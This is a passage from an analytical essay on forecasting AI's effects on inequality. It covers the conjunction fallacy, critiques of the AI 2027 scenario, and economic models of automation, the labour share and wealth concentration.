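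In the Linda problem, people read about a woman who cared about social justice as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Choosing the second breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. When the students were asked to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word, only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In another study, the researchers first asked students how typical Linda was of each group, so that they had already used her description before judging probability. This reduced the share who broke the rule from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who reasoned aloud. When 20 students were asked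 how many of 200 women like Linda would belong to each group, none broke the rule.

This objection matters for AI scenarios because a person who calls an unequal future "likely" may only mean that the story makes sense. That becomes a mistake about probability only if the person treats the story as a forecast, for example by selling shares because of it.

But misunderstanding can't explain all of the results. Tversky and Kahneman asked some students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. In another test, students could win $25 if a sequence of colours they picked came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Playing for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The shorter sequence appears every time the longer one does, so it was the better bet. Tversky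 and Kahneman didn't use the word "probability" in this test, and the forecasters in Istanbul gave their answers as percentages.

Hertwig and Kahneman later tested part of their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. One issue was the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" usually refers to everyone in either group, so "bank tellers and feminists" might too, and then the higher estimate would be correct. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman predicted that it would not. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports an experiment in which different groups each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit one of the descriptions. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar,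 Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, with one other category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2, with no other categories | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3, with five other categories to rank | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
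| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other categories | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's prediction was right in the second experiment and Kahneman's in the other two. Kahneman suggested that people reason more carefully about a single category but go by resemblance when comparing several. The large replication copied the design that had favoured Hertwig, but his clearer wording made no difference, so the ambiguity of "and" probably doesn't explain the error.

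The replication also used a second character, James, who had a bohemian childhood. Participants estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so they didn't commit the conjunction fallacy. The fallacy is real, but a vivid description doesn't always cause it.

### Training people to think in scenarios

If stories distort judgement, teaching people to write them might make their forecasts worse. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of this in a competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or to no training. The forecasters then predicted world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

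The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities given and what happened, so lower scores were better. Someone who said 90% scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't. Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. Among people who worked alone, the average score in the first week of a question was 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks, the scenario group did no better than the untrained group. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that both kinds of training improved accuracy by around 10% over four years of the tournament.

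The scenario course taught people to come up with several futures and warned them not to predict too much change. It also taught them to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than one, which was the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The result is good evidence that considering several scenarios can help a forecaster who keeps track of the total, but it provides little evidence about the effect of reading one gripping story.

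### What scenarios are good for

Many people who write scenarios aren't trying to estimate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman, who helped show how scenarios mislead, thought scenarios could also stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible.

Governments use scenarios to test plans. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties about AI in different ways to produce five stories. The stories leave out any response by the British government, because officials use them to work out what that response should be. A real government would probably respond to a crisis, so the stories aren't forecasts even in principle. The office expects the real future to mix elements from several of them.

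Writing a story can also expose a bad plan. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, claims that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. Suppose a government plans to tax AI companies' profits and give the money to people who lose their jobs. An author writing this month by month would soon have to decide what happens if the jobs disappear two years before the profits arrive, or if the companies report their profits in another country. These problems are worth finding even if the story has only a 5% chance of coming true.

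Planners who use only one scenario are more likely to let it anchor all their later estimates, according to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020). The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five, ranging from a collapse in AI investment to an explosion in machine intelligence. Its researchers chose them partly because they were thought-provoking. That is good for planning, but the share of the five that depict unequal futures isn't the probability of inequality.

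### How people read AI 2027

Marcus compared AI 2027 to the Linda problem, arguing that people love concrete scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He complained that the scenario gives no probabilities for alternative futures. He also said that it changes the subject when it reaches a technical gap. For instance, the reader learns that the president has seen one of the fictional AI systems in a briefing, but not how the system works. One of the research supplements does contain forecasts of when AI will write code better than the best humans, but only one of its three forecasters gave this at least a 50% chance of happening by 2027.

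The model behind those dates has also attracted criticism. It uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, this length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who checked the code pointed out what this implies:

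4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity within 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take people 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The modellers stop using the curve before that point, but most of the speed still comes from the 10% figure, for which they gave only brief arguments. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, accepted some of the criticisms and released a revised version, though he still disagreed about the method.

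The AI 2027 team also says that readers misunderstood how confident it was. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a commenter complained that Kokotajlo had told everyone there was a year or two left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable, saying the team had always given probabilities spread over several years. His own median date for human-level AI had been 2028, and he recalled Lifland's as 2030 or 2032. The commenter replied that many other people also thought the team was confident about 2027, which had become its claim to fame.

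Both were right. The authors had published their uncertainty, but they had also put a year in the title and written a story in which everything happens on schedule. People who remembered the story and forgot the supplements made the mistake we would expect from the experiments. None of the five supplements covers the distribution of wealth, so there is even less research behind the scenario's trillionaires than behind its dates.

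### A plot and a feature that many plots share

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as Marcus did, is the right way to estimate the probability of a whole plot, but estimating the probability of a single feature of the plot requires a different calculation.

Suppose a plot has five necessary steps. AI takes over a lot of office work, firms cut staff instead of expanding, the former employees can't find similar pay, many of them default on their debts, and the government acts too late. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole plot is:

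0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

If a plot has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the odds are about five to one against the whole plot. A reader may still feel that the plot is likely because every step is. The calculation doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Now take one feature of the plot, that the wealthiest tenth own a larger share of wealth than they do today. This could happen because a few AI firms face little competition and charge high prices. It could also happen because share prices rise in general, because income moves from wages to profits, or because governments cut taxes on capital to attract data centres. Suppose each of these has a 30% chance of happening and pushing the share up, and that they are independent. The probability that at least one does so is:

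1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.76

A detailed story of an unequal future can be improbable even if inequality is likely to rise. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of which seems unlikely. Someone who reads ten stories about AI and inequality, and correctly judges each one unlikely, may wrongly conclude that inequality won't rise.

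The 76% could easily be too high, however. Tetlock's experts overestimated the probability of specific possibilities once they had thought about them, and a person who has just listed four routes to inequality may do the same. If the true chance of each route is 15%, the chance of at least one falls to 48%.

AI could also spread wealth. If there are four independent routes by which it could do so, each with a 30% chance, there is a 58% chance that at least one route that concentrates wealth and at least one that spreads it will operate. The outcome would then depend on which were stronger. The chance that at least one route concentrates wealth and none spreads it is only 18%.

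The routes may also depend on the same assumption, such as that AI will be able to do most paid work cheaply. Suppose that none of them can happen otherwise, but that each still has an overall chance of 30%. If the probability of the assumption is q, the probability of at least one route is:

q × [1 − (1 − 0.3/q)⁴]

| Probability of the shared assumption | Probability of each route if it holds | Probability of at least one route |
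| --- | --- | --- |
| No shared assumption | 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 50% | 56% |
| 40% | 75% | 40% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the four routes always happen together, so listing all four adds nothing to listing one. The real routes are probably somewhere in between. A large shift from wages to profits depends heavily on what AI can do, but governments could cut taxes on capital even if AI fell short of expectations.

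Counting authors raises the same problem. Suppose writers are twice as likely to describe an unequal future if one is coming as they are if it isn't, and a reader starts with even odds. If ten writers reach the idea independently, the reader's odds of an unequal future should rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. If nine got it from the tenth, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1. If all ten would have written about inequality either way, as novelists might, the odds should stay even.

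People who write about AI read each other. Linas, Bloch, Hybrid Horizons and Citadel Securities all adapted the title of CitriniResearch's memo, some of them for pieces that disagreed with the memo. Many of the people who talk about a "permanent underclass" work in the same industry and probably heard the phrase from each other. Another author adds evidence by bringing new data or using a method that could have given a different answer.

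## Economic models: how automation divides income between capital and labour

Economic models can produce results that their authors didn't expect, and readers can change an assumption and recalculate to see whether the result changes. Most models of automation start from a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital.

### Two inputs and one elasticity

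A standard version is:

Y = A × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of work, A is the level of technology, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can use machines instead of people. When wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use 0.6% more capital per worker if σ is 0.6 and 1.5% more if σ is 1.5.

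Suppose that firms compete, so that each worker and machine earns what it adds to output. The function then implies a rule for dividing income:

capital share ÷ labour share = α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Accumulating capital raises capital's share when σ is above 1, because the exponent is positive, and lowers it when σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

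*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares capital to water in a desert. If a few people own all the oases and keep digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls faster than the quantity rises, so the owners earn less as a group. The same happens to owners of capital if machines are useless without people to operate them, but if machines stay useful however many there are, their owners earn more and more.

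For example, suppose capital earns a third of a country's income, and capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology and working hours stay the same.

| σ | Capital's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wages | Capital income per worker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 10% | +58% | +113% | −54% |
| 1 | 33% | +115% | +115% | +115% |
| 1.5 | 52% | +166% | +92% | +313% |

At σ = 0.6, owners have ten times as much capital, but their total income from it falls by more than half. At σ = 1.5, labour's share falls from 67% to 48%, but wages nearly double because workers get a smaller fraction of a much larger output.

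In this function, extra capital raises wages at any finite σ, though only slightly when σ is very large. Wages can fall only if something else changes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI as a special kind of capital that competes with labour for tasks. In its calibration, more AI lowers labour's share of income once σ exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only once σ exceeds about 3.03.

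Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a lower labour share would probably raise wages. The average wage is labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so it rises if output per hour grows by a larger factor than labour's share shrinks. They estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share raises wages by about 2.4%, and that wages would also rise in the eleven other rich countries they studied.

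The logic is sound, but the estimate is doubtful because it seems to depend on the unit used to measure capital. Autor and Kausik increase capital's weight in production while holding the technology level A fixed. With σ near 1, output per hour is roughly A times capital per hour raised to the power of capital's share. If an hour of work uses $200 of capital, increasing that power from 0.40 to 0.41 raises output by 5%. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, as 0.2, the same increase lowers output by nearly 2%. Autor and Kausik also point out that their result assumes competition. If labour's share falls because firms have gained the power to charge high prices, wages fall too.

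### Whether the elasticity has been above 1

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty claimed that σ has been above 1 for a very long time. If so, inequality grows whenever the rich reinvest their income, because the extra capital raises capital's share. According to Trammell, Piketty's only evidence was that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since, and that capital's share was also lower then. If σ were below 1, capital's share should have been higher when capital was scarcer.

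The economist Matthew Rognlie objected that these figures treat depreciation and housing misleadingly. Owners can't spend the income that covers depreciation. If output is 100 and capital earns 33, of which 13 covers depreciation, capital gets about 23% of income after depreciation. If the capital stock then doubles and σ is 1, output rises to 126 and capital earns 42, but depreciation doubles to 26. Capital's share is still a third before depreciation but falls to 16% after it. Accumulation can therefore reduce owners' spendable share even when σ is 1 or slightly higher.

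A housing boom can raise both the measured capital stock and capital's share, because houses provide shelter with hardly any labour and their prices can rise as land becomes scarce. Such a rise isn't evidence about whether machines can replace workers. When Rognlie excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, the capital stock and capital's share in Britain and France moved in opposite directions, as we'd expect if σ is below 1. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that Rognlie also attributed part of the rise in capital's share to firms' markups, the gap between their prices and their costs.

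Most other evidence supports Rognlie. Knoblach and co-authors reviewed 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. Trammell reports that their review strongly supports the view that capital is not a close substitute for labour in the US economy. Autor and Kausik put σ at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input.

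Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025) emphasises politics, calling inequality "first of all a social, historical, and political construction". That position doesn't require a high elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ), since governments can change who owns capital and how much tax its owners pay.

All these estimates describe machines that needed people to work with them. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because advanced AI and robots won't need people. Past values of σ are good evidence about ordinary investment but much weaker evidence about a technology that can take over new kinds of work.

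### Automation as a change in who does which task

If σ has been below 1, accumulating capital should have raised labour's share. But Autor and Kausik report that the US labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't require a high σ. It treats production as a list of tasks. For a shirt, these include spinning, weaving, design and accounting. Machines can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Automation lets machines do a task that only people could do before.

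In their model, the labour share is:

labour share = 1 ÷ (1 + [(1 − Γ)/Γ] × [(R/A_K) ÷ (W/A_L)]^(1 − σ))

Γ is labour's share of the tasks, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. W is the wage, R is the cost of renting capital, and A_L and A_K measure the productivity of labour and capital. When σ is 1, the labour share is Γ. Automation lowers Γ, so it lowers the labour share in the industry whatever the value of σ.

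Automation affects total pay in two opposing ways. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks to machines. The productivity effect is the extra demand for the remaining human work when cheaper production raises output. Total pay equals output times the labour share, so it falls if displacement reduces the share by a larger percentage than productivity raises output.

Suppose there are 100 equal tasks and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1. People do 60 tasks and machines do 40, and then firms automate five more. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 55%, so total pay rises only if output grows by more than 9%. If the machines do the five tasks at half the cost of workers, output rises by about 3% and total pay falls by about 6%. If they do them at a tenth of the cost, output rises by about 12% and total pay rises by about 2%. Total pay stays the same if the machines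 cost about a sixth as much as the workers. These figures hold the amount of capital fixed, and pay would be higher if people later built more machines.

Mediocre machines can be worse for workers than excellent ones. If a customer-service program is barely cheaper than the staff it replaces, they lose their jobs and no one else becomes much richer.

Technology also raises labour's share when it creates new tasks that people do better than machines, such as programming or maintaining new equipment. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also conclude that displacement became stronger and reinstatement weaker over the last three decades. They infer this partly from changes in industries' labour shares that other factors in the model can't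 explain, so some of what they count as automation may be something else, such as growing market power. However, they find that their estimates are consistent with direct measures of automation and new tasks.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt the common optimistic assumption that new tasks will protect workers from AI, as they did from earlier machines. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task a person can. They argue that new jobs combine basic abilities that people already had. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, but it involves deciding what one wants, typing, reading and judging the result. A machine with all these abilities could do the job as soon as it appeared. On this view, new tasks are a strong reason for optimism only while AI lacks some basic ability.

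### Why scarce human work can become more valuable

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, while factories need far fewer workers to make the same goods. Live music therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and spending tends to shift towards work that machines can't speed up. This shift, called the Baumol effect, can increase labour's share of income.

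Suppose a medical consultation costs $60 for the diagnosis and $40 for a nurse's care, and AI then cuts the cost of diagnosis to $6. If patients want as many consultations as before, the nurse's share of the bill rises from 40% to 87%, though the nurse's pay hasn't changed. This happens because patients can't use extra diagnoses in place of care. If they could, they would buy more diagnoses, and the nurse's share might fall.

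Continuing automation works against the Baumol effect, and might next take over part of the nurse's work. Korinek and Suh model this as a race. Their economy has tasks of varying difficulty that are poor substitutes for each other (σ is 0.5). Each year, machines become able to do a fixed percentage of the tasks that only people could do before. Households save some of their income and build more machines. The table shows the long-run results of their formulas, using their illustrative numbers.

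| Remaining human-only tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year | Labour share in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 12% | 12% | approaches 0 |
| 20% | 0 | approaches 0 |

At an automation rate of 1% a year, people eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn 57% of income, because the few tasks they do become so valuable. At 5%, wages grow faster because automation makes the economy much more productive, but labour's share of income is smaller. At 12%, wages grow by 12% a year while output grows by 18%. At 20%, automation advances faster than saving can supply machines, so there are too few machines to keep labour scarce, and wages fall to the level that a machine earns.

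Korinek and Suh write that labour's share of income approaches one in the third case. This looks like a mistake, because if output grows faster than wages for ever, labour's share must approach zero. A reader who missed it could cite the paper as proof that the Baumol effect eventually gives workers nearly all income, when in these formulas the effect can at best keep labour's share steady.

### When machines can do every task

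In the table above, automation is never complete, because some tasks always remain for people. In two other simulations, Korinek and Suh assume that human tasks have a maximum difficulty, which machines reach after 20 years in one simulation and after five in the other. Wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster case. From then on, output grows by 18% a year, but workers earn only what a machine earns, because a machine can do anything they can. With the starting values used, that is about 64% below the initial wage.

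In another simulation, a burst of automation takes over many tasks and leaves a long list of harder ones. Wages collapse here too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again. A fall in wages during the first years of powerful AI would therefore not prove that full automation was coming.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less pessimistic conclusion about wages but the same conclusion about labour's share. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while theatre is probably supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though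 people may still do some of it too, and some supplementary work may be left to people alone.

When all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, and H is the computing power it would take to do the work that people do. Before full automation, workers and computers made each other more productive. In this equation their contributions add up, so more computers no longer raise wages. A worker earns the value of the computing power it would take to do her work. Labour's share is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

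Restrepo roughly estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and all the world's computers together about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then perform 80,000 to 8 million times as many operations as today's computers. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, labour's share would still be close to 100% at today's level of computing power. AI may need far fewer, in which case the share would fall much sooner. The result describes a limit, which could be decades away even if both premises are right.

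Restrepo also proves that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn at least what they earned before, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least that much to stay. The result covers only total wages, so some workers could still earn less. It also depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

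This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers lose most of their pay, but the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start from today's economy. In their model, the wage is the same without any automation as under full automation. Today's wage is higher than both because workers have machines that can't run without them, and full automation removes that advantage. In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's work, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

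Restrepo also finds that the path of wages depends on what holds AI back. If computing power is scarce, total wages rise steadily, although workers in each occupation go through periods of falling pay as machines take over some of their tasks. If computing power is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, each breakthrough lets machines take over a task all at once. Wages can then drop suddenly, while people whose work AI can't yet do earn large temporary premiums.

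### Objections to the full-automation models

Korinek and Suh find that scarce natural resources make workers worse off. When they add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income to their model, wages peak after about ten years. The resource slows the building of new machines, so automation advances faster than the stock of machines grows. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than machines, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do. Restrepo replies that AI could also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the harm to workers.

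People may also want human beings to do certain jobs. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Restrepo doubts this would apply to therapy or medicine, because he thinks enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch. He may be right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well. His argument is weaker for sport, where spectators pay to watch people. Whether this preference would protect most workers depends on how much people would spend on work done by humans, which neither paper estimates.

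Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep growing fast enough. The yearly improvement in microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. If improvement stays slow, employers may find people cheaper than AI at many tasks for a long time. But they report that better algorithms improved the performance of language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. The same chips could therefore do much more work, at least until algorithms reach their own limits.

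### Models with people in the AI industry

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), workers produce the AI, which then competes with some of them. As AI improves, its price falls, and so do the wages of the workers it can replace. Wages rise faster than output for engineers and others who are essential for building AI, because AI firms and other employers compete to hire them. Wages grow in line with output for workers who are neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it, such as nurses.

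Under competition, all the income in this model goes to workers, because the model includes no machines or buildings that could earn a return. It can therefore show how AI affects inequality among workers, but not whether capital's share will rise. If one company controls AI, it charges more, so fewer firms adopt the technology. The replaceable workers then lose less, but the economy produces less and some income goes to the company as profit.

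Korinek and Suh also model workers whose skills resist automation for different lengths of time. In this version, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while most workers' pay collapses.

### Estimates for the next few years

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies a task model to the period up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper, which presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

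In the model, for every $100 that the economy would have produced without AI, it produces $132, of which workers get about $59 instead of $60, so owners of capital get the whole gain. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as management and office work, is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in other jobs is 34% higher, partly because the model includes no rapid progress in robotics.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, this fall in labour's share happens because AI takes over tasks faster than the economy can add capital, which raises the return on existing capital. It doesn't come from easy substitution between capital and labour, since they assume that σ is 0.5. They note that standard models give the opposite result in the long run, because people keep building machines until the return falls back to its usual level, and the gains then go to wages. That result requires that some tasks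 still need people.

The scenarios differ mainly in how much AI can do and how widely firms use it. In the modest scenario, output is 1.6% higher by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues describe as slightly above the estimate in Acemoglu (2025), *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affected 5% of tasks and made them 14% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.7%. In an April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated a gain of at most 0.71% over ten years, a figure he later revised. He thought even 0.71% might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn.

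The formula works well for small changes but becomes less reliable when AI transforms much of the economy. Larger inputs also give much larger answers. If AI made half of all tasks 50% cheaper, the formula would give 25%. The more dramatic scenarios differ from Acemoglu's estimate mainly in how many tasks AI takes over, and much less in how economies work.

Inequality can rise even if productivity gains are small. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income. He expects AI to increase inequality less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across demographic groups. But he finds no evidence that AI will reduce inequality in pay, and he shows that it could increase inequality even if it made low-skilled workers more productive at some tasks.

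### What the models can settle

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, gets opposite results from one model by changing its inputs. In one version, AI takes over many low-skilled tasks, makes it harder for workers to move into skilled jobs and makes existing machines obsolete, while few people own the profits. Automation then lowers consumption and the capital stock in the long run. With larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, automation raises both. Consumption also rises substantially if AI helps workers gain skills instead of making it harder. Bayraktar describes the pessimistic version as a stress test and, based on a comparison with US data, places the present economy near the boundary between the two.

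Economic theory can rule out some bad arguments by showing that labour's share of income can fall without pay falling, and that productivity can rise without pay rising. If all work were automated and markets were competitive, wages would equal the cost of the machines that could do the same work. If Restrepo's two premises hold, labour's share approaches zero.

But the algebra cannot show that the premises hold. Restrepo supports his premise about computing power by pointing to past growth, though that growth could slow down, and he assumes that AI will be able to do all work. Korinek and Suh also took the dates in their simulations from outside the model, choosing 20 years and 5 years because the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

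## Economic models: who ends up owning the capital

A rising capital share makes incomes less equal only if ownership is unequal, so the next step is to ask who owns the capital. A group's share of all income is:

income share = a × (its share of capital) + (1 − a) × (its share of wages)

If the wealthiest tenth of households own 70% of the capital and earn 30% of the wages, they receive 43% of all income when capital earns a third of it, 54% when capital earns 60%, and 70% when capital earns everything. Concentrated ownership matters little when the asset earns little. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60–80% of America's carrots, and this adds almost nothing to income inequality.

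In this example, automation raises inequality even though nobody's share of the capital changes. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, consider that effect small compared with the actual rise in US inequality. They argue that automation also concentrates ownership by raising the return on wealth.

### How automation can raise the return on wealth

In standard models, the return on capital eventually falls back to its usual level and workers get the gains. This happens because the models treat all households as one immortal saver who will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, such as 5%.

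Moll and colleagues drop the immortal saver. In their model, a fraction p of households lose their entire fortune each year and start again with only their wages. This stands for an heir who spends everything, a death without bequests, or a business whose product becomes obsolete. Because fortunes keep disappearing, households as a group hold a lot of capital only if they rebuild quickly, and they rebuild quickly only if the return is high. In the long run:

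r = ρ + p × θ × a

Here r is the return on wealth, ρ is the return at which savers would keep their wealth constant, a is capital's share of income after depreciation, and θ measures how much households dislike changes in their spending over time. With the paper's values of 4.5% for p and 2 for θ, a rise of ten percentage points in capital's share permanently raises the return on wealth by 0.9 percentage points.

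A higher return on capital can leave workers worse off even though the economy is more productive. Suppose automation raises productivity by 2.5%, capital earns 34.5% of income, and the cost of renting capital rises by 10%. Capital owners then gain about 3.5% of output, which is more than the 2.5% increase in productivity, so the average wage must fall.

It also makes large fortunes larger. If surviving fortunes grow at a rate γ, one that has lasted t years is e^(γt) times its original size, and a fraction e^(−pt) of households have lasted that long. Together these imply that the proportion of households with more than x times the original amount is x^(−p/γ). This is a Pareto distribution, in which the richest tenth of any wealthy group always own the same fraction of that group's wealth:

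share of the richest tenth = 10^(γ/p − 1)

If fortunes break up at a rate p of 4.5% and grow at a rate γ of 2.4%, the richest tenth of millionaires own 34% of all millionaires' wealth, and the richest tenth of that group own 34% of the group's wealth. If γ rises to 2.9%, both shares rise to 44%. Half a percentage point makes this much difference because the extra growth compounds for as long as a fortune survives. If γ reached 4.5%, fortunes would grow as fast as they broke up, and the distribution would never stabilize.

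### What the US calibration attributes to automation

Moll and colleagues applied the model to the United States between 1980 and 2014, when capital's share of income in non-financial companies rose from 34.5% to 42.8%. They assumed that automating routine jobs caused the whole rise, and that machines did the automated tasks 30% more cheaply than people. They allocated the automation among workers according to how much of their pay came from routine work. To match the concentration of top incomes in 1980, they added investors who borrow money to put into risky businesses.

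In the resulting economy, productivity is only about 2% higher than without the automation. Real wages fall by 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the pay scale and rise by 7% for those near the top. When capital income is included, total income falls by 5–10% for households in the bottom half and rises by 55% for the top 0.1%. The ratio γ/p, measured on top incomes, rises from 0.54 to 0.65, so the share of the top 1%'s income that goes to its richest tenth rises from 35% to 45%. In the immortal-saver model, the same automation raises incomes by 10–18% throughout the distribution.

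Moll and colleagues' model reproduces roughly 70% of the actual rise in top income inequality by one figure in the paper and about 75% by another. Both figures assume that automation explains all of the fall in labour's share, so they don't show how much of the rise automation actually caused. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that rising markups explain some of the fall. In their model, higher markups would affect top incomes similarly, so the link from capital's share to inequality may hold even if automation is only part of the cause.

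Timing is a bigger problem. The calibration compares two long-run positions, but top incomes in the model move from the old one to the new one much more slowly than actual top incomes rose, so the model explains less than 70% of the rise by 2014. It does better on returns. Safe interest rates fell after 1980, which seems to contradict the model, but Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealthy investors' portfolios rose by 0.5–2 percentage points, partly because they could borrow cheaply to buy businesses.

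### The argument of "Capital in the 22nd Century"

In Moll and colleagues' model, workers still earn wages and fortunes eventually break up, which limits inequality. In "Capital in the 22nd Century", from December 2025, Trammell and Patel ask what would happen if AI removed these limits. They assume no new redistribution and full automation, meaning that people may still work but nothing important depends on it.

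The models start from who owns capital today. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or have debts larger than their assets. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The essay originally gave a wealth Gini of 0.83, citing a UBS report that has since gone offline, so the starting point is uncertain.

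Some kinds of wealth would probably earn more than others, however. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. Shares in companies would gain much more. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each of those groups, the Gini coefficient for share ownership would be 0.90. The real figure must be higher, because ownership within each group is unequal.

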